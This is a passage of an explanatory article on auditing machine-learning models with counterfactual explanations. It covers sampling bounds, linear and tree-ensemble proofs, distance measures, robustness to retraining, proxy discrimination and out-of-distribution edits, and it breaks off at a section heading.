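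| Responsive share to rule out | Pairs for 95% confidence | Pairs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more pairs, while ruling out a share ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

Dodge and colleagues' model, whose decisions flipped for 23 of 1,015 defendants, would almost certainly have failed the 299-pair test, since the chance of drawing no flips is about one in a thousand. A model with a responsive share of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. For a lender with a million applicants, that share could mean 5,000 people whose decisions depend on the feature. The result also applies only to the population the auditor drew the pairs from. An auditor may learn little about real applicants from pairs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, or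 about next year's applicants from pairs built from last year's.

### When one counterfactual settles the question

For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues proved that a single counterfactual can replace all this sampling. A linear classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant, and predicts according to whether the total is above or below zero. The counterfactual must be the exact nearest one under the L2 (straight-line) distance. The auditor requests one for any input and checks whether the feature of interest has changed. The model is sensitive to the feature if and only if it has.

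The proof is short. Let g be the gap between the original input's total and zero, and let Δᵢ be the change in feature i. To flip the prediction, the changes must close the gap:

|w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … | ≥ g

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The length of the change, ‖Δ‖, is therefore at least g / ‖w‖. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when Δ is a multiple of w, so the shortest change moves every feature in proportion to its weight, with a negligible extra step to get past the boundary. Δ is never zero, because the two predictions differ, so Δᵢ is zero exactly when wᵢ is zero. A feature with zero weight never affects the prediction, and any other feature will flip it if it moves far enough.

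The loan rule from the beginning, salary plus five times savings, illustrates the result. The refused applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which is $25,000 short of the required score. With both features measured in dollars, the nearest approved input under L2 has a salary of about $75,962 and savings of about $29,808. Because both features change, this one query shows that the model uses both. The changes in salary and savings are in the ratio of 1 to 5, the same as their weights.

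The auditor could now reconstruct the whole classifier from the query, because the direction of the change reveals the relative weights and the counterfactual lies practically on the boundary. This makes the audit very efficient but defeats the purpose of keeping the model confidential. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the tension and suggest zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let an owner prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Their test also detects only whether a feature matters, and a feature with a tiny weight counts as mattering even if it affects hardly anyone. They show separately that, for inputs within a limited range, the responsive share is at most a constant times the size of the weight.

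### Why the result depends on the distance measure

With sᵢ for the scale of feature i, the weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is

|Δ₁| / s₁ + |Δ₂| / s₂ + …

One unit of distance spent on feature i moves the classifier's total by |wᵢ| · sᵢ. Spending any of it on a feature with a smaller product is a waste, so the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest product of weight and scale. (If two features tie for first place, any split between them is equally good.)

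That is why the synthetic counterfactual for the loan applicant changed only savings. An auditor who applied the one-query test to it would wrongly conclude that the model ignores salary. More queries would not help, because the products are the same for every applicant, so every counterfactual would change only savings.

Wachter and colleagues chose this distance because it yields short explanations that people can easily understand. Short explanations leave out features that matter, though, so they are convenient for an applicant but weak evidence for an auditor who wants to show that a feature has no effect. The auditor can test salary by asking for a counterfactual that changes nothing else. For a linear classifier with no limits on its inputs, one exists exactly when the salary's weight is not zero. Under L2, rescaling the features does not make the explanation leave out any that matter.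 With the loan example's scales of $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings, the nearest counterfactual has a salary of about $78,448 and savings of about $29,310, so both features still change.

The proof also holds only if features can take any value. The model with a, b and c is a linear classifier, but because its features can only be 0 or 1, the nearest counterfactual to (1,1,1) changes a alone, even under L2. If fractions were possible, the nearest counterfactual would be just beyond (0.78, 0.94, 0.94), with all three features changed. For the same reason, the test does not work when the counterfactual is the nearest record in a dataset. Yadav and colleagues explicitly allow the search to use the whole input space.

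The proof also fails for curved boundaries. Suppose a model with two features, p and q, returns yes when q is at least p². From p = 0 and q = −1, the nearest yes is at p = 0 and q = 0, so the counterfactual leaves p unchanged. Yet when q is 0.5, moving p from 0 to 1 turns a yes into a no. The counterfactual reflects only the slope of the boundary where it crosses, and that slope is zero at p = 0.

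With this curve, almost any other starting point would have exposed the role of p. A boundary made of steps can hide a feature's role from many starting points. For example, a lender might require an income of $50,000 from applicants under 70 and $60,000 from everyone else. A 40-year-old who earns $45,000 gets a counterfactual that raises income by $5,000, and every other refused 40-year-old also gets one that changes only income. Age decides the outcome only for people who earn between $50,000 and $60,000. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions such as "Is the income below $50,000?", have stepped boundaries like this one.

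### Decision paths and anchors

Yadav and colleagues studied decision trees with a different type of explanation. Their auditor receives the decision path, which is the list of questions the tree applied to an input to reach its prediction. If the feature of interest appears on the path, the auditor stops and answers yes. If it doesn't, the auditor picks a random question from the path, changes the input so that it takes the other branch, and queries the tree again. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

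In practice the auditor needed far fewer. The experiments used three public datasets and averaged the number of queries over 1,000 runs. These are the results for the deepest trees, which had up to 15 levels:

| Dataset | Feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover type | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
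| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These figures don't support counterfactual explanations, because no counterfactuals were involved. A decision path also reveals part of the model's internal structure, which a counterfactual does not. The comparison is slightly unfair to random testing, which stops only when a prediction flips. The path-based auditor stops when the feature appears in a question, even though both answers to that question may lead to the same prediction. To confirm that the prediction depends on the feature, the auditor would still have to find a responsive pair.

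The credit figures show how rare flips can be in an ordinary model. If each random test was one pair, an average of 905 tests before the first flip implies that about 0.11% of pairs flip. A 299-pair audit of that tree would have found no flips about 72% of the time.

Yadav and colleagues also tested anchors, which describe a region around an input where all or nearly all predictions are the same. Anchors thus describe unchanged predictions, and their value depends on the region. In the worst case, an anchor covers only inputs whose predictions the auditor could have deduced anyway, so it saves no queries. With more typical regions, anchors cut the number of queries the auditor needed to learn a linear classifier for the Adult income data by more than half.

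### Proofs that no counterfactual exists

Sampling can never rule out a small responsive share, but for some models a computer can prove that no flip exists. The best-studied of these models are tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and XGBoost's boosted trees, both popular for tabular data, are tree ensembles.

The proofs work because an ensemble only ever compares features with a fixed list of thresholds. If its trees ask whether income is below $30,000 and whether it is below $50,000, then $35,000 and $45,000 are the same to the model. The thresholds cut the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a single prediction. Nobody could check them one by one, since 30 features with ten thresholds each already give about 10³¹ regions. Instead, the auditor writes the question as a set of constraints and hands it to a solver, a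 program that can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. The constraints state that

- each feature lies in one of its intervals,
- each tree ends in the leaf that matches those intervals,
- the leaves add up to a different prediction, and
- the input stays within a given distance of the original.

Any values the solver finds that satisfy all the constraints are a counterfactual. If it proves that no such values exist, the prediction must stay the same throughout the region.

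Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, applied this to a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 measurements. They started with a small region around a patient's data and used the solver to look for a counterfactual. Whenever there was none, they enlarged the region by 1% and tried again. The search ended with a counterfactual and a proof that none existed in the previous, slightly smaller region. They suggest that an engineer could compare that counterfactual-free region with the known error of a measuring instrument, to make sure that noise alone can't change a diagnosis. Their forest had only ten trees, each with at most ten levels.

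Newer solvers handle larger models. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four exact methods on ten datasets, using models with up to 500 trees of depth 5 and up to 100 trees of depth 8. With the standard setting of 100 trees of depth 5, the two best all-round methods each found the nearest counterfactual and proved it was the nearest within 15 minutes for more than 99% of inputs. For one common type of random forest, the faster of the two typically took between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset. Khouna and colleagues note that quick approximate searches have returned counterfactuals more than ten times as far from the input as the nearest one.

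A proof that a counterfactual is the nearest also shows that no smaller combination of changes can flip the prediction. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual was 0.5 units away, so a salary change of less than $10,000 cannot lead to an approval, even if savings also change within the remaining distance. These solvers can also hold features fixed. If the auditor fixes everything except age and the solver finds no counterfactual, changing age alone cannot change the prediction for that person.

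### Proofs for every input at once

A harder question is whether a feature can change the prediction for anyone. To answer it, a solver must look for two inputs, anywhere in the input space, that differ only in that feature and receive different predictions. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that this problem is NP-hard even for a single feature, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, showed that it is still NP-hard when each tree has only one split.

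Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Suppose a model has four features, each 0 or 1, and returns yes when 3a + 5b + 9c + d is at least 12. The feature d can change the result only if the other three contribute exactly 11. No combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11, so d never matters, although its weight is not zero. If the threshold is 13 instead, d matters in one of the eight contexts, when a and c are 1 and b is 0. Any general method for deciding whether a feature like d matters would also solve the original problem, which is NP-hard. If the features could take any value, as in the theorem about L2 counterfactuals, it would be enough to check whether d's weight is zero.

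NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. Ahmad and colleagues tested boosted ensembles of 4 to 200 trees, with depths of up to 8, one feature at a time. With 200 trees of depth 6 and ten features, a check took about 16 seconds on average. With 100 trees of depth 8 and 28 features, some checks had not finished after an hour. By February 2026, Varshney and colleagues could verify ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. Their program was the first to handle models with more than two classes.

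Ahmad and colleagues used a solver to look for confident flips, in which the model gives one input a probability of at least 65% and the other a probability of at most 35%. They rounded the model's numbers in whichever direction made a flip easier to find, so if the solver finds none, that proves no confident flip exists. But it doesn't rule out smaller changes, such as the feature moving somebody from 51% to 49%.

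A positive answer has a different weakness, because the solver may find its pair among inputs that never occur. Varshney and colleagues show two images that a handwritten-digit model classified as a 3 and an 8, though both were meaningless blobs. They therefore added ways to steer the search towards inputs that resemble the training data, and found a more informative pair in which both images looked like a 3. A proof that no flip exists anywhere in the input space is therefore very strong evidence about real people, while a flip found in that space may be of little practical interest.

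*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a feature matters, not just whether it matters. Its program, XCount, estimates how many of an ensemble's regions are sensitive, meaning that another region differs only in the chosen features and has a clearly different output. The user sets the margin of error and confidence level. In one small example, two of nine regions are sensitive. In tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels, XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the best alternative.

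Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of its input space. But XCount gives every region the same weight, whether it contains thousands of applicants or none, so 1% of regions could contain far more or far less than 1% of applicants. XCount also counts large changes in the model's raw output, some of which don't change the decision.

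All these methods need access to the trees, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs cannot use them. Developers can also plan for verification from the start. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, studies a restricted class of boosted ensembles for which a computer can check robustness to small input changes in polynomial time, avoiding the worst cases of the general problem.

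### Checking a counterfactual from the model's owner

An auditor without access to the model depends on the owner for explanations, and the owner may have reasons to mislead. A lender trying to hide its use of age could supply counterfactuals that never change age. Yadav and colleagues discuss what an auditor can do if the predictions are genuine but the explanations may not be.

An auditor can easily check that a supplied counterfactual works by submitting it and seeing whether the prediction changes. Checking that it is the nearest counterfactual is much harder. Yadav and colleagues propose drawing random points from the ball centered on the original input, with the supplied counterfactual on its surface. If any of these points gets a different prediction from the original input, it is a closer counterfactual, so the model owner's claim to have supplied the nearest one was false. The auditor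 then repeats the search in a smaller ball that reaches only as far as the new point.

As with random pairs, failing to find a closer counterfactual proves little, and it proves less as the number of features grows. Suppose the model is a linear classifier and the owner supplies a counterfactual twice as far from the input as the nearest one. With two features, about 20% of the ball within that distance of the input lies across the decision boundary, so a few random points will probably show that a closer counterfactual exists. With 30 features, the share is only about 0.15%, and 299 random points would all miss it 63% of the time.

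If the auditor cares about one feature, testing it directly is simpler. Suppose the lender's counterfactuals change only savings, and the lender claims that salary plays no part. The auditor can raise a refused applicant's salary to $1 million and leave everything else unchanged. An approval would disprove the claim, whatever the true nearest counterfactual is.

Owners can misreport anchors too. An auditor can check an anchor by sampling points from its region and measuring how many have the stated prediction. Estimating that share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,445 points by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. Random testing needs 299 pairs to rule out a responsive share of 1%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects the owner of lying about anchors should ignore the anchors and test pairs at random.

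None of this helps if the owner answers every query from a different, better-behaved model. Yadav and colleagues see no way to detect that from the answers alone and suggest that the owner give the real model to a trusted third party. If the model is a tree ensemble, the third party could also use a solver to search for a counterfactual closer than the one the owner supplied. A proof that none exists would confirm the owner's explanation.

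## How the choice of comparison changes the result

Any result about a nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues used a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades to show how much this choice matters. Its three inputs were the student's grade average before law school, entrance-exam (LSAT) score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They expected the network to be biased against black students, as other models trained on the same data had been. They scaled its predictions so that the average was 0, then asked what would have to change about each of five students for the network to predict exactly 0.

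### One student under three distance measures

The third student was black and had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a prediction of −0.77. Each distance measure gave a different counterfactual:

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
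| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The unscaled measure treats one grade point and one exam point as changes of the same size, although grades vary over a much narrower range. The network responded more strongly to a grade point, so for one student the search raised the exam score by only 0.9 but the grade average by 2, to 5.3, which is impossible on a four-point scale. Other students' counterfactuals had grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

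When Wachter and colleagues scaled the squared differences, the grade average barely changed and the exam score rose by 5.4 points. When they used scaled absolute differences, which favour changing few features, the grade average did not change. The first row shows that the network did use earlier grades, but an auditor who saw only the last row might think it ignored them.

Scaling gets rid of the impossible grades, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that scaling is still somewhat arbitrary. Based on one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in the same job, while based on a competitor's data, the figure might be $10,000. The two lenders could then give different explanations for the same decision.

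Under the earlier loan rule, salary plus five times savings, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual changed only savings when the scales were $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for savings. If another lender uses the same rule but its customers' savings typically vary by only $3,000, the scale for savings becomes $3,000. Saving another $5,000 is then a distance of 1.67, while earning another $25,000 is still a distance of 1.25. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes only salary, although the model is the same.

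### Why only the black students changed race

At first the search gave meaningless values for race, such as −0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for the third student under the three measures. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. With this restriction, both black students became white in their counterfactuals under all three measures. None of the three white students changed race.

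Race seems to have mattered about equally to the predictions for all five students, judging by a calculation from the published figures that Wachter and colleagues did not make. Under the scaled absolute differences, the white students' counterfactuals changed only the exam score, and each exam point moved the prediction by about 0.034. The third student's extra 5.5 points therefore account for 0.19 of the required increase of 0.77, which leaves 0.58 for the change of race. The other black student's prediction had to rise by 0.83, and the counterfactual added 7.3 points, which also leaves 0.58 for race. Being black thus lowered a prediction by as much as losing about 17 exam points.

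The students started with different predictions. Both black students needed higher predictions to reach the average, and changing their race to white produced most of the increase. One white student also needed a higher prediction, but changing that student's race would have lowered it. Another white student's prediction was only 0.17 above the average, so the 0.58 drop from changing race would have taken it below the average.

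The remaining white student was predicted to score 0.54 above the average, and a change of race should have brought the prediction almost exactly to 0. The unrestricted search with unscaled differences found nearly this change, raising race to 0.9 and hardly altering the other features. The restricted search instead kept race at 0 and lowered the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, a result whose squared distance from the student is more than 30. It probably missed a counterfactual with race set to 1, which should exist at a distance of about 1.

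### Counterfactuals with no training data behind them

Even a counterfactual with sensible values may be in a region where the model's prediction has little support in the training data. A random forest, for example, can have a small pocket of approvals within a large area of refusals, even though the pocket contains no approved applicants from the training data. A search for the nearest approval may well return a point in that pocket.

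Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record and the prediction stays the same along the path. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket with no such record is unjustified, because every path out of the pocket crosses a decision boundary.

To look for such pockets around a given input, they found the nearest correctly classified training record from the other class. They drew a ball around the input that reached as far as this record, filled it with random points and ran the model on them. They then linked neighbouring points that the model assigned to the other class. A group of linked points counted as justified if it included the training record. They sampled further out from each remaining group until it reached another such record or stopped growing.

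They trained random forests of 200 trees on four datasets, and a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries, on one of them. These are the results for three of the datasets:

| Dataset and model | Test records with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average unjustified share of nearby counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
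| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The 81% measures how often a pocket was nearby, not how often a search ended in one. Laugel and colleagues tested that separately, using three search methods and only records for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, between 94% and 98% of the counterfactuals they found were justified. The worst result was 63%, on a small dataset of flower measurements. So the searches usually avoided the pockets, perhaps because some methods move further into the other class than necessary.

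The test also depends on how densely the random points fill the space. If only a narrow corridor connects a region to the training data, the test may miss the corridor and count the region as isolated. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no isolated regions because a single flat boundary separates the two classes.

Laugel and colleagues recommend using training records as counterfactuals where possible. This suits an auditor who wants to know what the model learned from its data. But a pocket, meaning a region where no training data supports the model's prediction, is still part of how the model behaves. If a future applicant's record could fall in that region, the auditor should report it as a fault.

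### Counterfactuals after retraining

Companies retrain their models regularly, and a counterfactual for the old model may not work for the new one. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often this happens when almost nothing has changed. For each of six datasets, they trained a neural network and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with one training record removed, and another 100 with all the data but a different random starting point. The table gives the average share of retrained networks for which a counterfactual no longer worked. These counterfactuals were found by minimising absolute differences from the original input.

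| Dataset | One record removed | New random start | New random start, after the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41% | 56% | 7% |
| Taiwanese credit | 30% | 78% | 4% |
| US home-equity credit | 30% | 43% | 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 44% | 35% | 0% |
| Fetal heart recordings | 7% | 29% | 1% |

On the sixth dataset, about epileptic seizures, a different search method did even worse, with a failure rate of 94% under both kinds of retraining.

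A nearest counterfactual is always vulnerable because it sits just across the decision boundary, where even a slight shift can put it back on the wrong side. Moving the counterfactual further from the original input is enough for a linear model, which has only one boundary to get away from. But a deep network's boundary bends, so a point that moves away from one part of it may approach another. In the experiments, distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and no more than 6% on five of the six datasets.

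As a remedy, Black and colleagues propose Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from an existing counterfactual and looks for a nearby point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. To find one, it maximises the network's average confidence at ten points along a straight line from an all-zero input to the candidate. The new counterfactuals rarely failed, but they were further from the original input. On the home-equity data, the average distance rose from 0.24 to 1.71.

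Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. They changed the random start, the training records, the labels, the training settings or the architecture, or made small changes to the trained network's weights. They kept the counterfactuals the same throughout. Averaged over all the changes, 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid, depending on the dataset. When the counterfactual was the nearest suitable record in the training data, 82% to 95% remained valid.

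Yet no kind of change altered more than 5% of the networks' predictions for ordinary test records, on average. A company could retrain a model, see almost the same predictions as before, and not realise that many of its old counterfactuals had stopped working.

The most reliable method, RobX, kept nearly all of its counterfactuals valid. It moves a candidate towards a training record around which the model's predictions are stable. On the home-equity data, this at least doubled the distance compared with Wachter and colleagues' method. Another method protects against small changes to a network's weights. On a breast-cancer dataset, it kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid after such changes, but only 11% after the network was retrained from a new random start. Its guarantee did not cover that kind of retraining, so a claim that a counterfactual is robust means little unless it specifies the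 change.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a search for realistic inputs on which a chosen share of retrained models agree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, covers similar guarantees for random forests and treats counterfactuals that hold for only one trained model as potentially misleading.

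A counterfactual that fails after the model is retrained is a serious problem for an applicant who has spent a year following its advice. It matters less to an auditor, because it still describes this year's model and the auditor can run the search again next year. Robust methods may make an audit less precise, because they keep counterfactuals away from the decision boundary and so don't show the smallest change that would flip the prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether a fault comes from the training procedure should run the same query on several retrained models and check whether the same features matter in each. The retraining experiments counted failed counterfactuals but did not make this comparison.

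Developers can also deliberately train a model so that its counterfactual explanations mislead people about how fairly it treats different groups (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*).

### Features that move together

Changing a single feature can produce an applicant who could not exist. Suppose an applicant is 45 and has been in the same job for 22 years. If the auditor changes the age to 25 and nothing else, the applicant has been in that job since the age of three. The model will still return a score, but no training record resembles this input, so the score depends largely on how that type of model handles unfamiliar cases. A linear model extends its straight line, while a decision tree gives the applicant the same score as everyone else in the same leaf. Two models that agree about every real applicant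 may therefore disagree about this one.

Some features can be changed without changing others. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a well-known hiring study in which academics judged the same CV with either "John" or "Jennifer" at the top and tended to favour John. Both versions were believable, so the difference in treatment was easy to interpret. Changing an applicant's age or occupation seldom gives such a clear comparison.

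Barocas and colleagues discuss a lender that looks at income and length of employment. A refused applicant learns that a higher income would have been enough and finds a better-paid job, but this resets the length of employment to zero and may lead to another refusal. If the applicant had stayed and waited for a raise, both features would have increased, and a smaller increase in income might have been enough.

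More generally, Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations which pick out a few features rest on four assumptions:

- A change in a feature's value corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only to the decision at hand.
- The model is stable over time, responds to each feature in one direction and has only two outcomes.

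For people who receive explanations, the main concern is that a change that pleases the lender may harm them elsewhere. For auditors, the assumptions about scale and about the model's behaviour matter more. A model might favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. An auditor then can't reliably infer from a counterfactual with three years in the job how the model would treat someone with six. A lender also usually sets an interest rate, and the changes that would secure a loan at a high rate may differ from those that would secure one at a low rate. An auditor who only asks what would lead to an approval could miss discrimination in the rates.

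Barocas and colleagues also warn that an explanation that favours features people can easily change may hide a decision's dependence on race. The company usually chooses the scale, the target and which features may change, so it has a lot of freedom to produce explanations that suit it.

### Why a flat result for race does not clear a model

When one feature is a proxy for another, even a perfectly accurate single-feature edit can give false reassurance. Suppose that a lender approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, except in one district, where it requires $60,000. It doesn't use race. Suppose also that black and white applicants have the same incomes:

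| Income | Share of each group | Decision outside the district | Decision in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 or more | 30% | Approval | Approval |
| $50,000 to $59,999 | 20% | Approval | Refusal |
| Less than $50,000 | 50% | Refusal | Refusal |

If 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the district, the lender approves 34% of black applicants and 46% of white applicants. Yet changing only an applicant's race never changes the decision, so the feature sensitivity for race is zero. Testing more pairs would never reveal the gap in approval rates.

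Changing the district would flip the decision for the 20% of applicants in the middle income band. This shows that the model uses the district, but not that the district is a proxy for race. To establish that, the auditor needs population data on the racial makeup of the districts. Comparing approval rates between racial groups would measure the gap directly. Neither test can show whether the lender has a legitimate reason for the higher threshold.

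Real models are harder to check because information about an applicant's race may be spread over many features, such as district, first name, school and shopping habits. Changing any one of them might barely affect the score, even though together they identify race quite well. Removing suspicious-looking features doesn't reliably help. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Nina Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which models that relied mainly on features people considered fair were slightly more racist, and also less accurate.

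If the output stays the same when only the race field changes, this shows that the model doesn't respond to the field itself. That is useful to know if the law or company policy forbids using the field, but it isn't evidence that people of different races get similar treatment.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Edits to text cause the same problem as impossible applicants. To find out whether a classifier relies on a word, researchers often delete the word or replace it with a blank symbol and see how the prediction changes. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the result can depend on factors an explanation should not reflect.

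When a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, a researcher can test a word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol and comparing the two predictions. The model never saw that symbol in training for this task, so its prediction for the symbol comes from its earlier training, its settings and its random starting point. The word's measured importance then partly reflects those influences too.

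Hase and colleagues trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two text-classification tasks, with ten random starts for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and compared five ways of filling the gaps. In one comparison, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was more than 10 points lower when they replaced the missing words with zeros than when they used the blank symbol. The missing information was the same, so the difference must have come from how they filled the gaps.

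Their solution was to include every training text twice under the same label, once in full and once with most of its words removed. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of only 0.7 points.

Training models on texts with gaps changed how important words appeared to be. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence the most. With a simple random search, confidence dropped 56 points for ordinary models and 32 points for those that had seen gaps in training. Because these were different models, the 24-point difference doesn't directly measure the error in the first figure, but it suggests that much of the 56-point drop came from the strangeness of the edited texts.

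*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to tabular data and images. During training, the method generates counterfactuals for some of the training records and penalises the network when these counterfactuals look unlike real members of the target class. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original records, to teach the network to ignore tiny changes.

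On three of four real tabular datasets, the counterfactuals were about 10% closer to real records than those of an ordinary network. On the fourth, a census dataset with many categorical features, they showed no clear improvement. The method can also protect a feature such as age, which is meant to make the network depend on it less. On one credit dataset, a measure of sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but on another it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, so developers still have to check the result. The method is also of little use for auditing an existing model, because retraining would replace the model being audited.

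### When an unrealistic edit is the right test

Hase and colleagues reject the common objection that, with strange inputs, nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input looked unfamiliar. They argue that for one trained model the cause is clear, since the prediction changed when someone replaced part of the input. Whether the prediction would also have changed if the model had seen such inputs in training is a question about a different model.

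Testing a model on an impossible applicant can reveal something true about the function the model computes, and that function is what matters when an engineer wants to know whether a feature reaches the model at all. The researcher who found a flat curve with the What-If Tool didn't need realistic edits, since the bug would have made the curve flat for any input. Unrealistic edits are also appropriate if a rule forbids any use of a feature, or if strange inputs may occur in practice through typing errors, faulty sensors or deliberate attacks.

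Counterfactual explanations are much less useful for finding out how many real people a feature affects, or what a model has learned about the world, than for checking the model's sensitivity to its inputs. If a forest model gives a strange score to a 25-year-old who has worked for 22 years, the auditor has learned how the model behaves where it has no training data. It would be a mistake to present the result as evidence about young applicants.

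Image classifiers are an extreme case. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign a photograph to a different class. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original. That seems right if the purpose is to explain why a classifier recognised a cow, but in a security test the invisible change is the fault the tester is looking for.

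A search that accepts only realistic counterfactuals can hide a model's poor representation of the target class, so Altmeyer wants counterfactuals to be faithful to the model first and plausible second. The search method ECCCo tries to achieve this by favouring inputs that are typical of the target class according to the model. If the model has learned the class poorly, the counterfactuals will look odd, and the auditor will see the problem.

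### Recorded neighbours, causal edits and generated images

The simplest way to avoid impossible people is to compare the applicant with somebody in the records, whose combination of features has actually occurred. If the model classified this neighbour correctly and the neighbour was in the training data, the counterfactual is also justified in Laugel and colleagues' sense. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments, recorded neighbours remained valid counterfactuals after the model was retrained more often than the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search, though they were usually further from the original.

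The drawback of comparing two real people is that they usually differ in several features, and if the auditor switches these one at a time, the intermediate inputs may be impossible. Suppose a 45-year-old with 22 years in a job is compared with a 25-year-old with two. The order of the switches matters, because changing age first creates a 25-year-old who started the job at three, while changing the years in the job first creates a believable 45-year-old who recently changed employer. An auditor can also switch both features together, but the test then can't separate their effects.

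Causal edits handle linked features more directly, because the auditor changes one feature and then updates everything that depends on it, such as savings after a raise or length of employment after a change of job. This can reveal discrimination through a proxy. In the lending example, changing an applicant's race and updating the district accordingly would change some decisions, even though race is not an input to the model.

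The causal result depends on the auditor's assumptions. To change an applicant's race along with the features it affects, the auditor needs to know where that applicant would have lived if they were of another race, and no dataset records this for an individual. Two auditors who make different assumptions may reach different verdicts on the same model. It is therefore sensible to also report the result of changing race alone, since this requires no assumptions about the world and shows how much of the causal result comes from the model's direct use of race.

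Changing even a single feature of a photograph is difficult, because the features people care about are not separate inputs. Shukla asks whether a classifier recognises a cow by its body or by the grass around it. One of Shukla's methods divides the image into regions, then finds the regions most associated with grassland and the regions that contributed most to the classification. A large overlap between the two sets suggests that the classifier depends on the grass. A counterfactual test would go further by replacing the grass with sand and leaving the cow unchanged.

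An image generator can make that replacement, but it may also alter the lighting, blur the cow's outline or leave faint traces that affect the classifier's output. The counterfactual then depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their block animals with a program that controlled every feature, but nobody can control every feature of an ordinary photograph.

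An auditor can check whether the generator caused the classifier's error by having it reproduce the original photograph, including the grass. If the classifier no longer recognises the cow, the generator has changed something besides the background. The auditor can also replace the grass with several different backgrounds, because a classifier that fails only on sand may have a problem with sand rather than a dependence on grass.

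## Comparisons with feature-importance scores

Every feature-importance score depends on a comparison between the input and something else, and the three best-known methods, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME, make different comparisons. This is easy to miss because the user sees only one number per feature, whereas a counterfactual query requires someone to choose an edit or a distance measure. Feature-importance scores were much more common than counterfactual explanations among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed.

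### What the three methods compute

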